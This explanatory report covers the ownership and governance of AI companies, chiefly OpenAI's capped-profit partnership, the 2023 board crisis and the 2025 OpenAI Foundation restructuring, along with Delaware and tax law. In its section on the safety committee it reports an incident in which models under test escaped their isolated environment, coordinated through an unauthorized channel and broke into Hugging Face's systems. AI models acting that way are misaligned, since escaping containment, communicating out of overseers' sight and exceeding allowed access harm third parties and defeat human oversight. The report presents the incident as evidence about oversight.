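# For-profit AI companies and the funds meant to share their returns: structures and governance tradeoffs

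## How ownership, control and profit can be separated

Several AI developers have paired a for-profit company with a second body meant to pass part of the company's value to the public. At OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, that body is a nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation, which also appoints the company's board. Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, has committed 5% of its shares to a fund it owns, while a separate trust with no financial stake elects most of its directors. Researchers and legislators have proposed other versions, including public funds that would own shares in AI companies on behalf of citizens. A *distribution vehicle* is a body that holds shares or claims on an AI company in order to pass their value to others.

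These arrangements differ in who votes, who gets paid and when, who may change the terms, and who can go to court over them. The answers depend largely on ordinary American corporate and tax law, above all the law of Delaware, where both OpenAI and Anthropic are incorporated.

### Why AI developers need investors

Training a frontier model, one of the most capable of its time, takes large numbers of specialized chips, data centers to house them and highly paid researchers. Developers must pay for all of this well before the model earns anything. A charity can accept gifts and borrow money, but it cannot sell shares because nobody may own its profits. Investors who put in billions usually want part of the proceeds. In May 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, conceded that raising money might be easier for a "fully normal company" but cited OpenAI's mission as a reason not to become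 one (Fortune, 2025).

A conventional Delaware corporation can constrain founders with a mission, because its directors must work for the long-term value of the stock. They may favor workers, customers or the public only as far as doing so serves that end, as the law firm Potter Anderson explains in *Delaware Makes it Easier for Corporations to Become Public Benefit Corporations* (2020). In the best-known case, *eBay v. Newmark* (2010), a Delaware court struck down a defensive share plan at craigslist, the classified-advertising site. Craigslist's two controlling shareholders ran it largely as a community service and had adopted the plan to preserve that culture after eBay acquired a minority stake. The court reasoned that the directors had chosen a for-profit form and therefore had to promote the company's value for its stockholders.

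An AI developer may make promises that shareholders would find hard to accept. OpenAI's 2018 charter includes a "stop-and-assist" commitment to stop competing with, and start helping, another safety-conscious project that shares its values if that project comes close to building artificial general intelligence first. Not For Private Gain, a campaign by former OpenAI employees and others, listed this commitment among the safeguards at stake in the company's 2025 restructuring plans. If a conventional company's board kept such a promise, it would be giving up the business to help a rival, and stockholders could replace or sue the directors.

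### Votes and money in a company of 100 shares

A share carries several rights, which a company can separate in its charter (its certificate of incorporation). *Economic rights* are claims on profits, dividends or sale value. *Voting rights* are the power to elect directors or decide matters put to shareholders. The Delaware Code's *Stock and Dividends* provisions let a company issue classes of shares with full, limited or no voting rights.

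A company might have 100 ordinary shares, owned by investors, founders and staff. Each share carries one vote and a right to 1% of whatever the company pays out. The founders then create one special share, which elects three of the five directors but receives no payouts, and give it to a trust. Someone who bought all 100 ordinary shares would still choose only two directors. If a buyer paid $1 billion for the company, each ordinary share would bring its owner $10 million and the trust would get nothing. Until then, the trust's three directors can outvote the other two on who runs the company, whether to recommend a sale and whether to pay a dividend, since stockholders by default have a right only to dividends that the board declares.

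Two rules in the Delaware Code protect this arrangement. Under *Directors and Officers*, a charter may reserve certain board seats for one class of stock, and only that class may then remove those directors without cause. Under *Amendment of Certificate of Incorporation; Changes in Capital and Capital Stock*, a charter amendment that would weaken the rights of one class needs a majority of that class as well as a majority of all voting stock. The holder of the single special share can therefore veto an amendment that would strip the share of its powers.

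Real companies have gone nearly as far. Bumble, the dating-app company, went public in 2021 after issuing two shares that carried votes but no economic rights. One gave the founder, Whitney Wolfe Herd, about 250 million votes, and the other gave the investment firm Blackstone about 344 million. The voting terms let the two cast 92.2% of all votes. A stockholder challenged the terms, but Delaware's Court of Chancery upheld them in *Colon v. Bumble, Inc* (Laster, 2023). Herd and Blackstone did have money at risk, because they owned large stakes in the partnership beneath the listed company. The trust in the example has no money at risk, so it neither gains from chasing profit nor loses if the business does badly.

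A more common design gives insiders' shares ten votes each and all other shares one vote each. Laster points out that insiders can then keep firm control with only 10% of the economic ownership.

*Dilution* is the fall in a holder's percentage when a company issues new shares. Suppose a charity owns 10 of the 100 ordinary shares, and the company sells 25 new ones to pay for chips. The charity's holding drops from 10% to 8%. Whether it is any poorer depends on the price:

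- If the company was worth $1 billion and the new shares sell for the full $10 million each, the company is now worth $1.25 billion. The charity's 8% is worth $100 million, as before.
- If the new shares sell for $5 million each, the company is worth $1.125 billion and the charity's holding $90 million.

"Dilution" can mean a fall in a shareholder's percentage of a company or a loss of value when the company sells new shares below market value. *Dilution*, a primer on stock vocabulary (Hadzima, 1994), notes that investors in publicly traded companies mostly mean the second. A promise to give the public "a percentage" of an AI company is also exposed to the first each time the company raises money. The special share is exposed to neither, because it elects three directors whether there are 100 ordinary shares or 10,000.

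A *warrant* can restore some of the charity's lost stake. *Warrant*, a glossary entry from the law firm Orrick, defines it as a right to buy a set number of shares at a set price within a set time. The board may also attach conditions. Say the charity has a warrant for five more shares at one cent each, which it can use only if the company's value rises tenfold. If that happens and the charity uses the warrant, it will own 15 of 130 shares, or 11.5%, and everyone else's percentage will shrink a little. If the value does not rise tenfold in time, the warrant expires. An ordinary warrant brings no dividends or votes until the holder uses it.

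### The legal forms and their duties

Share classes determine who picks the directors but not what the directors must do, which is why craigslist's controlling shareholders lost in court to a minority shareholder. The directors' duties, like the rules on disclosure and payment, come from the legal form of each body. In the United States, these duties and rules are roughly as follows.

| Form | Who owes duties to whom | What it must disclose | What it must pay out |
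|---|---|---|---|
| Nonprofit corporation (public charity) | Directors, to the organization and its charitable purpose | A public annual tax return, with finances and top salaries | No general annual minimum; no profits to insiders |
| Private foundation | The same | A public annual return that also lists grants and large donors | About 5% of investment assets a year |
| Public benefit corporation | Directors, to the company and its stockholders, with a duty to balance other interests | A report to stockholders every two years | Nothing |
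| Purpose trust | Trustees, to the purpose in the trust document | Generally nothing to the public | Whatever the trust document requires |
| Limited liability company (LLC) | Managers, to the company and its members, unless their agreement changes this | Little beyond a short formation certificate | Whatever the agreement requires |
| Donor-advised fund (DAF) | The host charity's directors, to that charity | The charity's combined totals for all such accounts | No annual minimum for each account |

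A nonprofit has no owners who could sue on their own behalf, so the state attorney general is the main enforcer of its purpose. That is why former OpenAI employees and other charities took their objections to the attorneys general of California and Delaware, as Fortune reported. Delaware also prohibits a nonprofit corporation without stock from merging with a public benefit corporation.

Unlike a family trust, a purpose trust has no beneficiaries, so nobody has a beneficiary's usual right to sue the trustees. The trust document normally names someone to enforce the purpose instead, and a court can appoint someone if it does not. The trust's only significant asset can be a voting share.

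The LLC is the most flexible of these forms because it rests on a private agreement among its members. In Delaware, that agreement can widen, narrow or remove the managers' duties, except for a minimum of good faith and fair dealing. It can also bind managers tightly, as the agreement for OpenAI's earlier operating company did by putting the charitable mission above everything else. Not For Private Gain objected in 2025 that directors of a public benefit corporation would have no such primary duty unless its charter added one. When an LLC has a single owner, the agreement may constrain that owner very little, because the owner writes it and can usually rewrite it unless a contract or some other commitment gives an outsider a say.

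With a donor-advised fund, the donor gives shares or cash to a public charity, normally takes the tax deduction immediately, and can then recommend grants. The charity legally owns the assets and may refuse a recommendation. The donor cannot take the assets back, but federal law sets no deadline for distributing any of them to an operating charity.

### Delaware's public benefit corporation

A *public benefit corporation* (PBC) is a for-profit company whose charter names at least one public benefit. Under the Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* subchapter, the board must balance the stockholders' financial interests, the best interests of people whom the company's conduct materially affects, and the named benefit. The statute does not rank these three considerations or require the company to give anything away or limit what investors earn.

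The balancing duty gives directors wide discretion. A decision satisfies the duty if it is informed, disinterested and not one that "no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve". Directors owe no duty to the people the public benefit is supposed to help. Unless the charter provides otherwise, a director's failure to strike the balance does not count as bad faith or disloyalty for liability purposes if the director has no conflict of interest. Directors are therefore unlikely to have to pay damages for that failure if the charter has the usual clause shielding them.

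Only stockholders can sue over the balance, and the plaintiffs must together own at least 2% of the outstanding shares. If the company is listed on a national stock exchange, they need 2% or $2 million worth of shares, whichever is less. If a company is worth $300 billion and all its shares have equal value, plaintiffs need $6 billion of stock while it is private and $2 million once it is listed. Listing a company that large therefore allows many more stockholders to sue.

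The disclosure requirements are also modest. At least every two years, the board must give stockholders a statement of its public-benefit objectives, the standards it uses to measure progress, the facts on how the company has done, and an assessment of whether it met those objectives. The company doesn't have to publish the statement or get outside certification unless its charter or bylaws require it.

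Leaving the PBC form has become easier. When Delaware introduced it in 2013, a company needed the approval of 90% of every class of stock, voting or not, to enter or leave. According to Potter Anderson, legislators lowered the threshold to two-thirds of the voting stock in 2015 and removed the special threshold altogether in July 2020. Like most charter amendments, leaving now requires by default a board resolution and then the approval of a majority of the outstanding voting stock. A charter may require a larger vote, and removing that requirement takes the same larger vote. In the company of 100 shares, holders of 51 ordinary shares could approve the amendment, but only after the trust's three directors had proposed it. In a PBC without a share like the trust's, the investors who elect the board can also remove the public purpose.

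xAI, the AI company that Elon Musk founded, did give the purpose up. SilverFlume's *Filing History* (2023), from Nevada's business registry, dates the company's formation to March 9, 2023, and Musk set it up as a benefit corporation, that state's version of the form. By May 9, 2024 it had ended that status, according to state records that CNBC obtained and reported in August 2025. Nevada's rules are in several ways stricter than Delaware's. Under the Nevada Revised Statutes' *Benefit Corporations* chapter, leaving takes two-thirds of the votes in every class, including classes that normally have no vote. The company must publish a yearly report that measures it against an independent standard, and a single director can sue over a failure to pursue the public benefit, as can a holder of 2% of a class. A two-thirds rule protects a dissenting minority if it is big enough. It does nothing for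 the public when the owners agree among themselves. In May 2025, a year after the change, Fortune was still naming xAI among the AI companies that had chosen the public benefit form.

### What a private foundation may own and must spend

Federal tax law divides charities into public charities, which typically have broad support or meet certain other tests, and private foundations, which are usually funded by one donor, family or company. Private foundations face tighter rules, two of which matter a great deal to anyone planning to give away shares in an AI company.

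Section 4942 of the Internal Revenue Code requires most private foundations to distribute roughly 5% of the market value of their investment assets for each year, by the end of the following year. Grants and the reasonable costs of running charitable work both count. A foundation whose only asset is $10 billion of shares in a company that pays no dividends must distribute about $500 million a year, either by selling shares to raise the money or by giving the shares themselves to charities. The rule makes the foundation distribute money early and reduces a holding that might have been worth more later.

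The other rule limits how much of a business a foundation may own. The IRS's *Excess business holdings of private foundation defined* gives the general ceiling as 20% of a corporation's voting stock, minus whatever is owned by the foundation's "disqualified persons", insiders such as large donors, the foundation's managers and their families. If a founder who endowed the foundation owns 15% of the votes, the foundation may own 5%. If unrelated people have effective control of the company, the ceiling rises from 20% to 35%, and the same foundation could own 20%. A foundation with no more than 2% of the votes and 2% of the total share value complies whatever the insiders own. In a company worth $500 billion, that allows a stake of up to $10 billion.

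The rules are looser for nonvoting stock, which the foundation may own in any amount as long as the insiders together hold no more than 20% of the votes (or 35%, where outsiders control the company). A foundation can thus collect a large part of a company's profits if it gives up its say in running the company. Using a holding company does not avoid the limits, because the tax authority treats the holding company's shares as belonging to its owners in proportion to their stakes.

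The penalties are heavy enough to force a sale. According to the IRS's *Taxes on excess business holdings*, a foundation over the limit pays 10% of the value of the excess for each tax year, then 200% if it still holds the excess when the period for disposing of it ends. For shares received as a gift, the U.S. Code's *Internal Revenue Code* allows a longer period of five years. The Treasury may grant five more if the gift is unusually large and complex and the foundation has tried to sell but could have done so only far below market value.

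Public charities are mostly exempt from this limit, so whether a nonprofit may keep a controlling stake in an AI company can depend on its tax classification. The limit does apply to donor-advised funds, even though public charities host them. The U.S. Code treats these funds as private foundations for business holdings and counts the votes of the donor, the donor's family and companies they control toward the limit. A founder with more than 20% of a company's votes who moves voting shares into such a fund therefore generally starts the same five-year period.

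## OpenAI's capped-profit partnership, 2019 to 2025

OpenAI began in December 2015 as a Delaware nonprofit funded by donations, and its founding papers ruled out "the private gain of any person". The Verge's *All the evidence revealed so far in Musk v. Altman* (2026), a catalog of exhibits from co-founder Elon Musk's lawsuit, includes tax returns that show revenue of about $13 million in 2016 and $33 million in 2017. In September 2017 two other founders, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, proposed a for-profit company in which Musk would own 51.2%, but the talks collapsed over how much control he would have. Musk left the board in February 2018 and told Sam Altman that December that OpenAI needed billions of dollars a year to be a serious rival to Google.

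OpenAI expected to need billions of dollars and knew of no existing legal form that would let it raise the money and still put its mission first. Altman's answer was a limited partnership, in which a *general partner* makes the decisions and *limited partners* invest money for a share of the profits. OpenAI (2019) announced it on March 11, 2019 as OpenAI LP and called it a "capped-profit" company, meaning that an investor's total return is limited to a fixed multiple of the sum invested and any excess goes to a nonprofit. The first investors included the venture capital firm Khosla Ventures and the charitable foundation of Reid Hoffman, who also sat on the board of OpenAI's nonprofit.

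### How the nonprofit kept control

The nonprofit, OpenAI, Inc., was the sole owner of a small company, OpenAI GP, which was the partnership's general partner. Microsoft later took a minority interest in a company one level below the partnership, and OpenAI GP managed that company too. The nonprofit's board therefore controlled the whole group, whatever share the investors held (Aprill, Loui and Horwitz, 2024, *Board Control of a Charity's Subsidiaries*). The nonprofit kept control partly for tax reasons. When a charity joins a partnership with private investors and keeps control, courts presume that the partnership mainly serves the charity's purpose, which helps protect its tax exemption.

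The nonprofit's claim on profits was weaker than its control. In its 2020 tax filing, OpenAI reported that the nonprofit had contributed a license in exchange for a partnership interest, after an independent appraisal and a vote by the independent directors. Aprill and colleagues infer from a later filing that the interest amounted to 50% or less.

Investors accepted unusually weak rights. In a box at the top of the August 2018 term sheet, OpenAI advised them to view any investment "in the spirit of a donation". It also warned them that it might never make a profit and could reinvest all its cash, and that the nonprofit's directors owed duties only to the nonprofit. Only a minority of directors could hold financial stakes at any one time, and Altman took no equity. Directors with stakes could not vote on matters where investors' interests might conflict with the mission, including any decision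 to pay investors and staff.

### The order of payment

OpenAI's announcement covered the cap and where the excess would go, but not who stood ahead of whom. The fullest account of the order comes from Sacra's *OpenAI capped-profit compensation model*, by a firm that researches private companies. It is a reported order and not one that OpenAI set out in its announcement. Once the directors without stakes had approved a payout, the money would go out as follows:

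1. The earliest investors and the employees collect until they reach their caps.
2. Microsoft recovers the $13 billion it invested.
3. Microsoft collects more, up to a cap of its own.
4. The nonprofit receives everything that remains.

OpenAI capped first-round investors' returns at 100 times their investment. In TechCrunch's example, the cap for someone who invested $10 million would take effect after $1 billion in returns. If that investor's share of the profits would otherwise have been $3 billion, the investor would keep $1 billion and give up $2 billion. Under the reported order of payments, the nonprofit would not receive that $2 billion until Microsoft had reached its own cap.

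The well-known 100-times cap applied only to the first round. OpenAI negotiated the cap in advance with each limited partner and expected the multiples to fall as the risk fell. Altman said in 2021 that the cap was in "single digits now", according to the forum post *Info on OpenAI's "profit cap"*. A cap of seven times would limit the return on a $10 million investment to $70 million.

The same post cites reports in The Information and The Economist that OpenAI had changed the rules so that the caps would rise by 20% a year. OpenAI has not acknowledged such a general rule. If it applied to the first-round investor, the $1 billion cap would reach about $2.1 billion after four years and $6.2 billion after ten. A cap that grows this fast works more like a limit on the annual rate of return, and an investor who waits long enough for a payout may never reach the cap.

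### Employees' profit units

Employees held units, which were claims on a share of future profits, because the partnership had no ordinary stock. Many of the rules appear in OpenAI's *Amended and Restated Limited Liability Company Agreement of Aestas, LLC* (2023), which governed a holding company for staff. By default, a quarter of a grant vested after one year and the rest vested monthly over the next three. Employees needed the company's consent to transfer units. People who left kept their vested units but had no right to cash them in, and the company could buy those units at fair market value at any time.

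Under a harsher condition, anyone who left and did not sign a general release of legal claims within 60 days lost all their units, including vested ones. OpenAI also wrote this condition into an exit agreement.

In practice, employees made money by selling units to investors in *tender offers*, which the company organizes. OpenAI GP, a subsidiary of the nonprofit, managed the holding company and decided how many units people could sell, at what price and to whom. heise online's *OpenAI receives fresh money from Microsoft, Nvidia & Co* describes one sale at a company valuation of $86 billion. Staff could turn their units into cash years before the company had any profit to distribute, while the nonprofit would be paid last. Brockman received a stake when OpenAI created the for-profit in 2019, and by the 2026 trial it was worth about $30 billion, according to *Greg Brockman Defends $30B OpenAI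 Stake*.

### Microsoft's terms

Microsoft invested $1 billion in 2019, $2 billion in 2021 and $10 billion in 2023, according to Quartz (2026). It did not take part in the round with the 100-times cap. The first deal made Microsoft OpenAI's preferred partner for selling any technology short of artificial general intelligence (AGI). Brockman told Fortune (2019) that OpenAI had no obligation to license any particular technology. AGI is hard to define, but TechRepublic's *How OpenAI’s Corporate Structure Works and Why Changing It Matters* cites a report that the two companies defined it for contract purposes as a product that generates $100 billion in profits.

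Microsoft earned some income from the partnership whether or not OpenAI made a profit. OpenAI shared 20% of its revenue with Microsoft, and by March 2025 Microsoft had made $9.5 billion in sales from the relationship as a whole, according to *Ilya Sutskever Stands by His Role in Sam Altman’s OpenAI Ouster*.

The profit terms came out at the trial of Musk's lawsuit, which ended with the judge dismissing the claims (KTVU, *Federal jury verdict sides with OpenAI's Altman over Elon Musk*). In January 2023, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, sent its board a memo projecting a return of $92 billion, about seven times its $13 billion investment. A footnote showed Microsoft's cap rising 20% a year from 2025, GeekWire reported from the courtroom. Bloomberg's *Microsoft Targeted $92 Billion Return on Early OpenAI Investment* (2026) gives the same target. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive,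 confirmed the figures and said that the return could just as easily have been zero.

David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School who testified for Musk, said that under the 2023 agreement OpenAI had to generate $275 billion to satisfy every capped claim. The nonprofit held one of those claims. The agreement valued its intellectual property at $60.8 million and entitled it to 100 times as much, $6.08 billion. That was about 2.2% of the total, compared with a third for Microsoft, according to Luciano-Adams (2026), in *Microsoft CEO Testifies in Oakland Trial, Defends Partnership with OpenAI*. The nonprofit would collect the remainder only after the $275 billion, and Schizer pointed out that the yearly increases would reduce that remainder.

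The table applies these figures to three possible payouts. The last column assumes that all the other claims, not only Microsoft's, grew by 20% a year for four years. Neither column includes anyone who invested after the 2023 agreement.

| Total paid out | Nonprofit's part at the 2023 targets | Nonprofit's part after four years of 20% increases |
|---|---|---|
| $275 billion | $6 billion (2%) | Its own capped claim at most |
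| $500 billion | $231 billion (46%) | Its own capped claim at most |
| $1 trillion | $731 billion (73%) | $442 billion (44%) |

A company could therefore return hundreds of billions of dollars to its backers, more than almost any business ever has, and leave the nonprofit with very little. If returns reached a trillion dollars, the nonprofit would be one of the largest beneficiaries, possibly the largest, but each year of delay would cost it a lot of money.

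OpenAI replied with its own experts, including the tax lawyer Daniel Hemel. According to ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates*, Hemel found that 92% of the 100 largest American charities had for-profit subsidiaries, and that it was not unusual for a subsidiary to be larger than its parent. His evidence shows that the structure was common among large charities, but it has little bearing on whether $6.08 billion was a fair claim for the nonprofit whose technology the business started from.

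### The board crisis of November 2023

On November 17, 2023, the nonprofit's board dismissed Altman as chief executive. Directors cited a lack of candor and concerns about safety procedures. Helen Toner, who voted for the dismissal, wrote afterwards that the decision was about the board's ability to supervise the company.

The board had clear legal authority for the dismissal. Most of the directors who voted for it were independent and had no stake in the for-profit companies. They owed the investors no duties, and no investor had a vote. Aprill and colleagues argue that the directors were fulfilling their duties if the public accounts of the dispute are right. The board could in theory have gone much further. In a passage that the programmer Simon Willison quoted, the financial columnist Matt Levine imagined a board that built a superintelligence, paid the investors their capped return and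 cut ties with them. The investors in that scenario had no legal recourse because they had agreed to the terms.

But the investors and staff could leave, and nearly all of OpenAI's employees threatened to quit unless Altman came back. By November 18, Nadella had Microsoft's lawyers preparing papers to set up a new company for the departing team, and Microsoft offered jobs to Altman, Brockman and anyone else who wanted to follow. Toner testified in 2026 that the offer made the employees' threat far more credible and "changed the calculus for us" about how best to pursue the mission. Altman returned within days, and most of the directors who had voted to dismiss him left.

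OpenAI had been arranging a sale of existing shares at a valuation of $80 billion to $90 billion, and many employees stood to gain from it. Aprill and colleagues suggest that the staff's protest letter would have been more persuasive if the signatories had not had that interest. Loyalty to Altman and dismay at the board's poor explanation may also have motivated them, and the public record does not show how much each motive mattered. The nonprofit formally had power over the employees too, since its subsidiary decided when they could sell their units, but blocking a sale would only have given them another reason to leave.

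Nadella then had some influence over the new board. He testified that he opposed two possible directors, Diane Greene and Bing Gordon, because of their ties to Microsoft's competitors. He also suggested Sue Desmond-Hellmann, who joined later. Nadella said that Altman and other insiders had asked for his advice and that the board could have ignored it. Bret Taylor, the new chair, said that the outgoing board technically appointed its successors. Microsoft also gained a nonvoting observer at board meetings.

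Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group, told California's attorney general that the events of November 2023 made the nonprofit look like the subordinate partner. That seems to describe their bargaining power accurately. The nonprofit lost none of its formal rights that month, and the same structure stayed in place for almost two more years. But its position was weak because the company needed Microsoft's computing power and several hundred employees who were free to resign, and the board could not secure either by a vote.

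### Why investors disliked the caps

By August 2024, Fortune (2024) was reporting that OpenAI might change its capped structure to keep investors happy. Investors had several reasons to want a change, and they did not all want the same one.

Early backers had the most to gain from lifting the caps. Advisor Perspectives (2025) names Khosla Ventures, Infosys and Peter Thiel as early backers. Someone who invested when OpenAI was small could plausibly earn 100 times the investment, and under the cap would then gain nothing from further growth. For the Japanese investment company SoftBank, which invested at a high valuation in 2025, a 100-times return on $30 billion would be $3 trillion. A cap that high would hardly matter to SoftBank, though a single-digit multiple would.

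Newer investors also disliked being paid after Microsoft. Holmes, Drew and Koehn report in *Why Microsoft Will Likely Keep Its Iron Grip on OpenAI’s Future Profits* that Microsoft's claim on future profits lowered the value of these investors' stakes, and that some of them privately hoped Microsoft would give up part of it. Microsoft could veto any change to that claim and did not want one. The nonprofit's board controlled the company but could not renegotiate the order of payment by itself.

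In October 2024 investors put $6.6 billion into OpenAI at a valuation of $157 billion, on the condition that the company change its structure within two years. Accounts differ on what would happen if it missed the deadline. The Peak, citing documents seen by The New York Times, reported that the investment would turn into debt. Transformer's *Is OpenAI being fair to its non-profit?* adds that OpenAI would have to repay the money with 9% interest, which comes to about $7.8 billion after two years. According to heise online, the investors held notes convertible into a little over 4% of the shares, and they could ask for their money back or try to negotiate a larger stake. ITPro's *OpenAI just raised $6.6bn in funding, but it drove a hard bargain*, drawing on Reuters, reports such rights for only some of the investors.

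The nonprofit kept its right to refuse under every version of this condition, but refusing would have a financial cost for a company that was losing money and had already spent about $7 billion on training models that year. In December 2024, OpenAI's board publicly confirmed that it was planning a new structure, and Fortune (2024) described the old one as an obstacle to raising more money. Some newer investments may have been uncapped even before the change. In May 2025, Levine (2025) wrote in *OpenAI Will Get A Bit More Normal* that every investor's cash flows had been capped "until recently". The caps ended for everyone in October 2025, when conventional stock replaced the profit interests, according to OpenAI's *Our structure*.

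### The case for the caps and the case against them

The caps are easiest to defend if OpenAI becomes extremely successful. Brockman once described an outcome in which "all but a fraction is returned to the world", and the arithmetic supports this if profits are large enough. In *OpenAI Moves To Complete Potentially The Largest Theft In Human History*, the blogger Zvi quotes a calculation by the writer Garrison Lovely, who used the economist Anton Korinek's estimates of AGI's potential value to value OpenAI at $30.9 trillion. At the 2023 targets, everyone other than the nonprofit would together receive less than 1% of that. Even if all their claims grew by 20% a year, they would take about 26 years to reach the full $30.9 trillion.

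Another advantage of the caps was that investors agreed to them early, when profits above the caps were a remote prospect, so the public did not have to win a share of the money from investors after it had arrived. For several years the caps did not stop OpenAI from raising money. Microsoft invested $13 billion with its return capped at about seven times that amount, and OpenAI became one of the most valuable startups in the world. Not For Private Gain's *An Open Letter* asks why safeguards that Altman had described to Congress in 2023 as important to the mission became obstacles to it a year later.

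OpenAI argued in May 2025 that the caps made sense when a single AGI effort seemed likely to dominate, but not with many strong AI companies competing. An investor who can buy uncapped shares in a rival will want a lower price or better terms to accept a cap. If OpenAI raises less as a result and falls behind, the nonprofit's claim on its extreme profits is worth nothing. This argument is stronger for the single-digit caps of later rounds than for the original 100-times cap, which few late investors could expect to reach.

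A less self-interested objection to the caps is that they gave the nonprofit almost nothing to spend in the meantime, because it was paid last. Nadella knew of no full-time employees at the nonprofit before March 2026, and he knew of no grants it had made. Ordinary shares would have been worth something at every level of success, and the nonprofit could have sold some or borrowed against them. A charity that expected OpenAI to become a very large but not world-changing company would have preferred shares to a claim on whatever was left after $275 billion.

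The choice therefore depends on how likely one thinks enormous profits are, and OpenAI's founders thought them likely enough to design the company around that possibility. On that view, the nonprofit should have been slow to give up its claim on profits above the caps. But the caps were set by private contracts, and the public could not vote on them or see most of the terms. Everyone with the leverage to change the caps, including Microsoft, the 2024 investors and the employees, stood to gain if the caps rose or disappeared.

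## The OpenAI Foundation since 2025: control and a 26% stake

On October 28, 2025, OpenAI replaced the capped claims on its profits with ordinary stock. The nonprofit was renamed the OpenAI Foundation, and its for-profit business became a Delaware public benefit corporation, OpenAI Group PBC. OpenAI said the Foundation held a 26% stake at closing, worth about $130 billion. Microsoft held roughly 27%, and current and former employees and other investors held the remaining 47%. The Foundation is no longer paid last, but it gave up its right to all profits above the caps.

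OpenAI's first plan, from December 2024, would have given the nonprofit a financial stake but no control. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025) cites reports that the stake then under discussion was worth about $30 billion, or 9% to 19% of the company depending on the valuation. OpenAI abandoned the plan under pressure from the attorneys general of California and Delaware.

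Besides its stock, Microsoft received a commitment from OpenAI to buy another $250 billion of Azure cloud services, according to Fortune (2025), though it gave up its exclusive position as OpenAI's cloud provider. Microsoft keeps its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods until 2030 or the verification of AGI, whichever comes first. Under the old structure, Microsoft's rights did not extend to AGI, which the nonprofit alone was to govern. Not For Private Gain lists the end of that arrangement as one of the public's losses, because the nonprofit could previously have chosen not to sell AGI at all.

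### The Class N shares

The Foundation controls the company through special shares called Class N common stock. (Anthropic also has shares called Class N, with very different rights.) OpenAI set out the Foundation's powers in a memorandum of understanding that it signed with the California Attorney General (2025). Only the Foundation's board may appoint directors of OpenAI Group, and it may also remove them. The Group needs the Foundation's written approval to do any of the following:

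- change its stated mission or its corporate governance guidelines;
- sell the company or its material assets;
- issue more Class N shares;
- create other stock that votes on directors, with an exception for some Class B common stock;
- amend its charter or bylaws in a way that disproportionately harms the Class N holder.

These rights last as long as the Foundation keeps its Class N shares, and only its board can give them up. The memorandum does not tie the rights to the size of the Foundation's economic stake. OpenAI can therefore sell new stock to investors without weakening the Foundation's votes, though each sale reduces the Foundation's percentage of the profits.

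The Foundation can remove directors, but so can a two-thirds vote of shareholders, according to Not For Private Gain. Shareholders other than the Foundation can remove no more than a third of the board in any 12 months. If every share carries one vote and the Foundation votes its 26% against a removal, owners of about 90% of the remaining stock would have to support it. At closing, Microsoft's votes and the Foundation's would have been enough to block a removal. Removal gets easier as the Foundation's percentage falls, so at 15%, the support of owners of about 78% of the other stock would be enough. Investors could then remove a director who put the mission ahead of their returns, but the Foundation would still choose the replacement.

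### Two boards with nearly the same members

At closing, the Foundation had eight directors, seven of whom also sat on the Group's board. The eighth, Zico Kolter, chairs the Foundation's Safety and Security Committee and attends the Group's meetings as a nonvoting observer. OpenAI says the overlap is meant to avoid "fragmented governance".

The overlap weakens the Foundation's power to hire and fire, since most of its directors would be supervising themselves. They owe their duties to the charity and its mission when they sit on the Foundation's board, but on the Group's board they must also weigh the stockholders' financial interests on most matters. The California memorandum requires yearly training on the difference, which the Group's own chief compliance officer and outside lawyers provide. Robert Weissman of Public Citizen told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the nonprofit's control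 was "illusory", because it had never visibly imposed its values on the business.

Both attorneys general required the Foundation to have a second director who is not on the Group's board by late October 2026. In July 2026 OpenAI appointed David Vélez and Robin Vince to both boards. Not For Private Gain (2026) points out that both men run companies that are significant OpenAI customers. On September 9 the Foundation announced that Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, had joined its board. If Christiano stays off the Group's board, OpenAI has met the condition, though directors who sit only on the Foundation's board would still be a small minority of it.

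A majority of the Group's directors must also be independent, meaning they are not employees or managers and have no relationship that could compromise their judgment. The Group's board decides who meets that test.

### The safety committee

The Foundation's control is strongest on safety. In most decisions, the Group's directors must balance stockholders' interests against other people's, as in any Delaware public benefit corporation. On safety and security, the Group's charter requires them to consider only the mission, not stockholders' financial interests.

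The Foundation's Safety and Security Committee can make OpenAI reduce a risk or stop a model's release, even when the company's own risk thresholds would allow the release. OpenAI also promised California a contract that would give the committee an "effective approval right" over the Group's actions on safety and security.

Kolter testified in May 2026, during Musk's lawsuit, that the committee had twice formally requested a delay of a model and had caused other delays by asking for more information. He said that nobody had pushed back. His testimony is the best public evidence that the nonprofit has control in practice, although OpenAI has not said which models the committee delayed or why.

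A security incident in 2026 raised doubts about how much the committee knows. On July 21, OpenAI disclosed that models under test had escaped their isolated environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. About 1,200 AI agents had communicated through an unauthorized channel, and around 700 of them took part in the attack. OpenAI's staff had linked suspicious activity to the test on June 27 but advised that they did not need to stop it. Not For Private Gain could not establish whether anyone had told the committee about the earlier failures. Afterwards, OpenAI said the committee would oversee its investigation.

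The committee's power to halt a release is of limited use against a danger that arises during testing unless its members hear about the danger in time. They are part-time directors, and Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the Foundation employs anyone to help them oversee the company. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified that the Foundation was a "grantmaking organization" and that the corporation was the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety".

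The limits of the committee's authority are also unclear because OpenAI has not published its definition of "safety and security", its contract with the committee or the September 2024 board resolution setting out the committee's powers. Outsiders cannot tell, for example, whether a Pentagon contract falls within the committee's remit. Not For Private Gain regrets that the mission-only duty does not explicitly cover lobbying, where commercial interests could also conflict with the mission.

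### Other conditions for the restructuring

The safety committee's powers and the Class N rights were among about 20 commitments that OpenAI made before the two attorneys general agreed not to object. The table lists several others, with their status in Not For Private Gain's September 2026 review.

| Subject | Commitment in the California memorandum | Status in September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Mission | The Group has the same mission as the Foundation and publishes the OpenAI Charter | In place |
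| Advance notice | The Foundation gives 21 days' notice before agreeing to a change of control, a new mission, weaker Class N rights or a headquarters outside California | No known event that required notice |
| Support | The Group gives the Foundation the staff, technology and services it reasonably needs, free of charge | Agreement not public |
| Public report | The Group reports on its progress toward the mission at least once a year | First report not yet published |
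| Meetings | Foundation directors are available to meet the attorney general's office twice a year, and senior Group staff every quarter | No public information |
| Board committees | Only independent directors oversee audits, pay and nominations | Membership not confirmed |

If the Foundation and the Group disagree about what support is reasonable, the Foundation's board decides. This right is valuable in principle because it lets the charity demand the people and computing tools it needs to supervise a much larger company. But most of the directors who would have to make that demand also sit on the Group's board.

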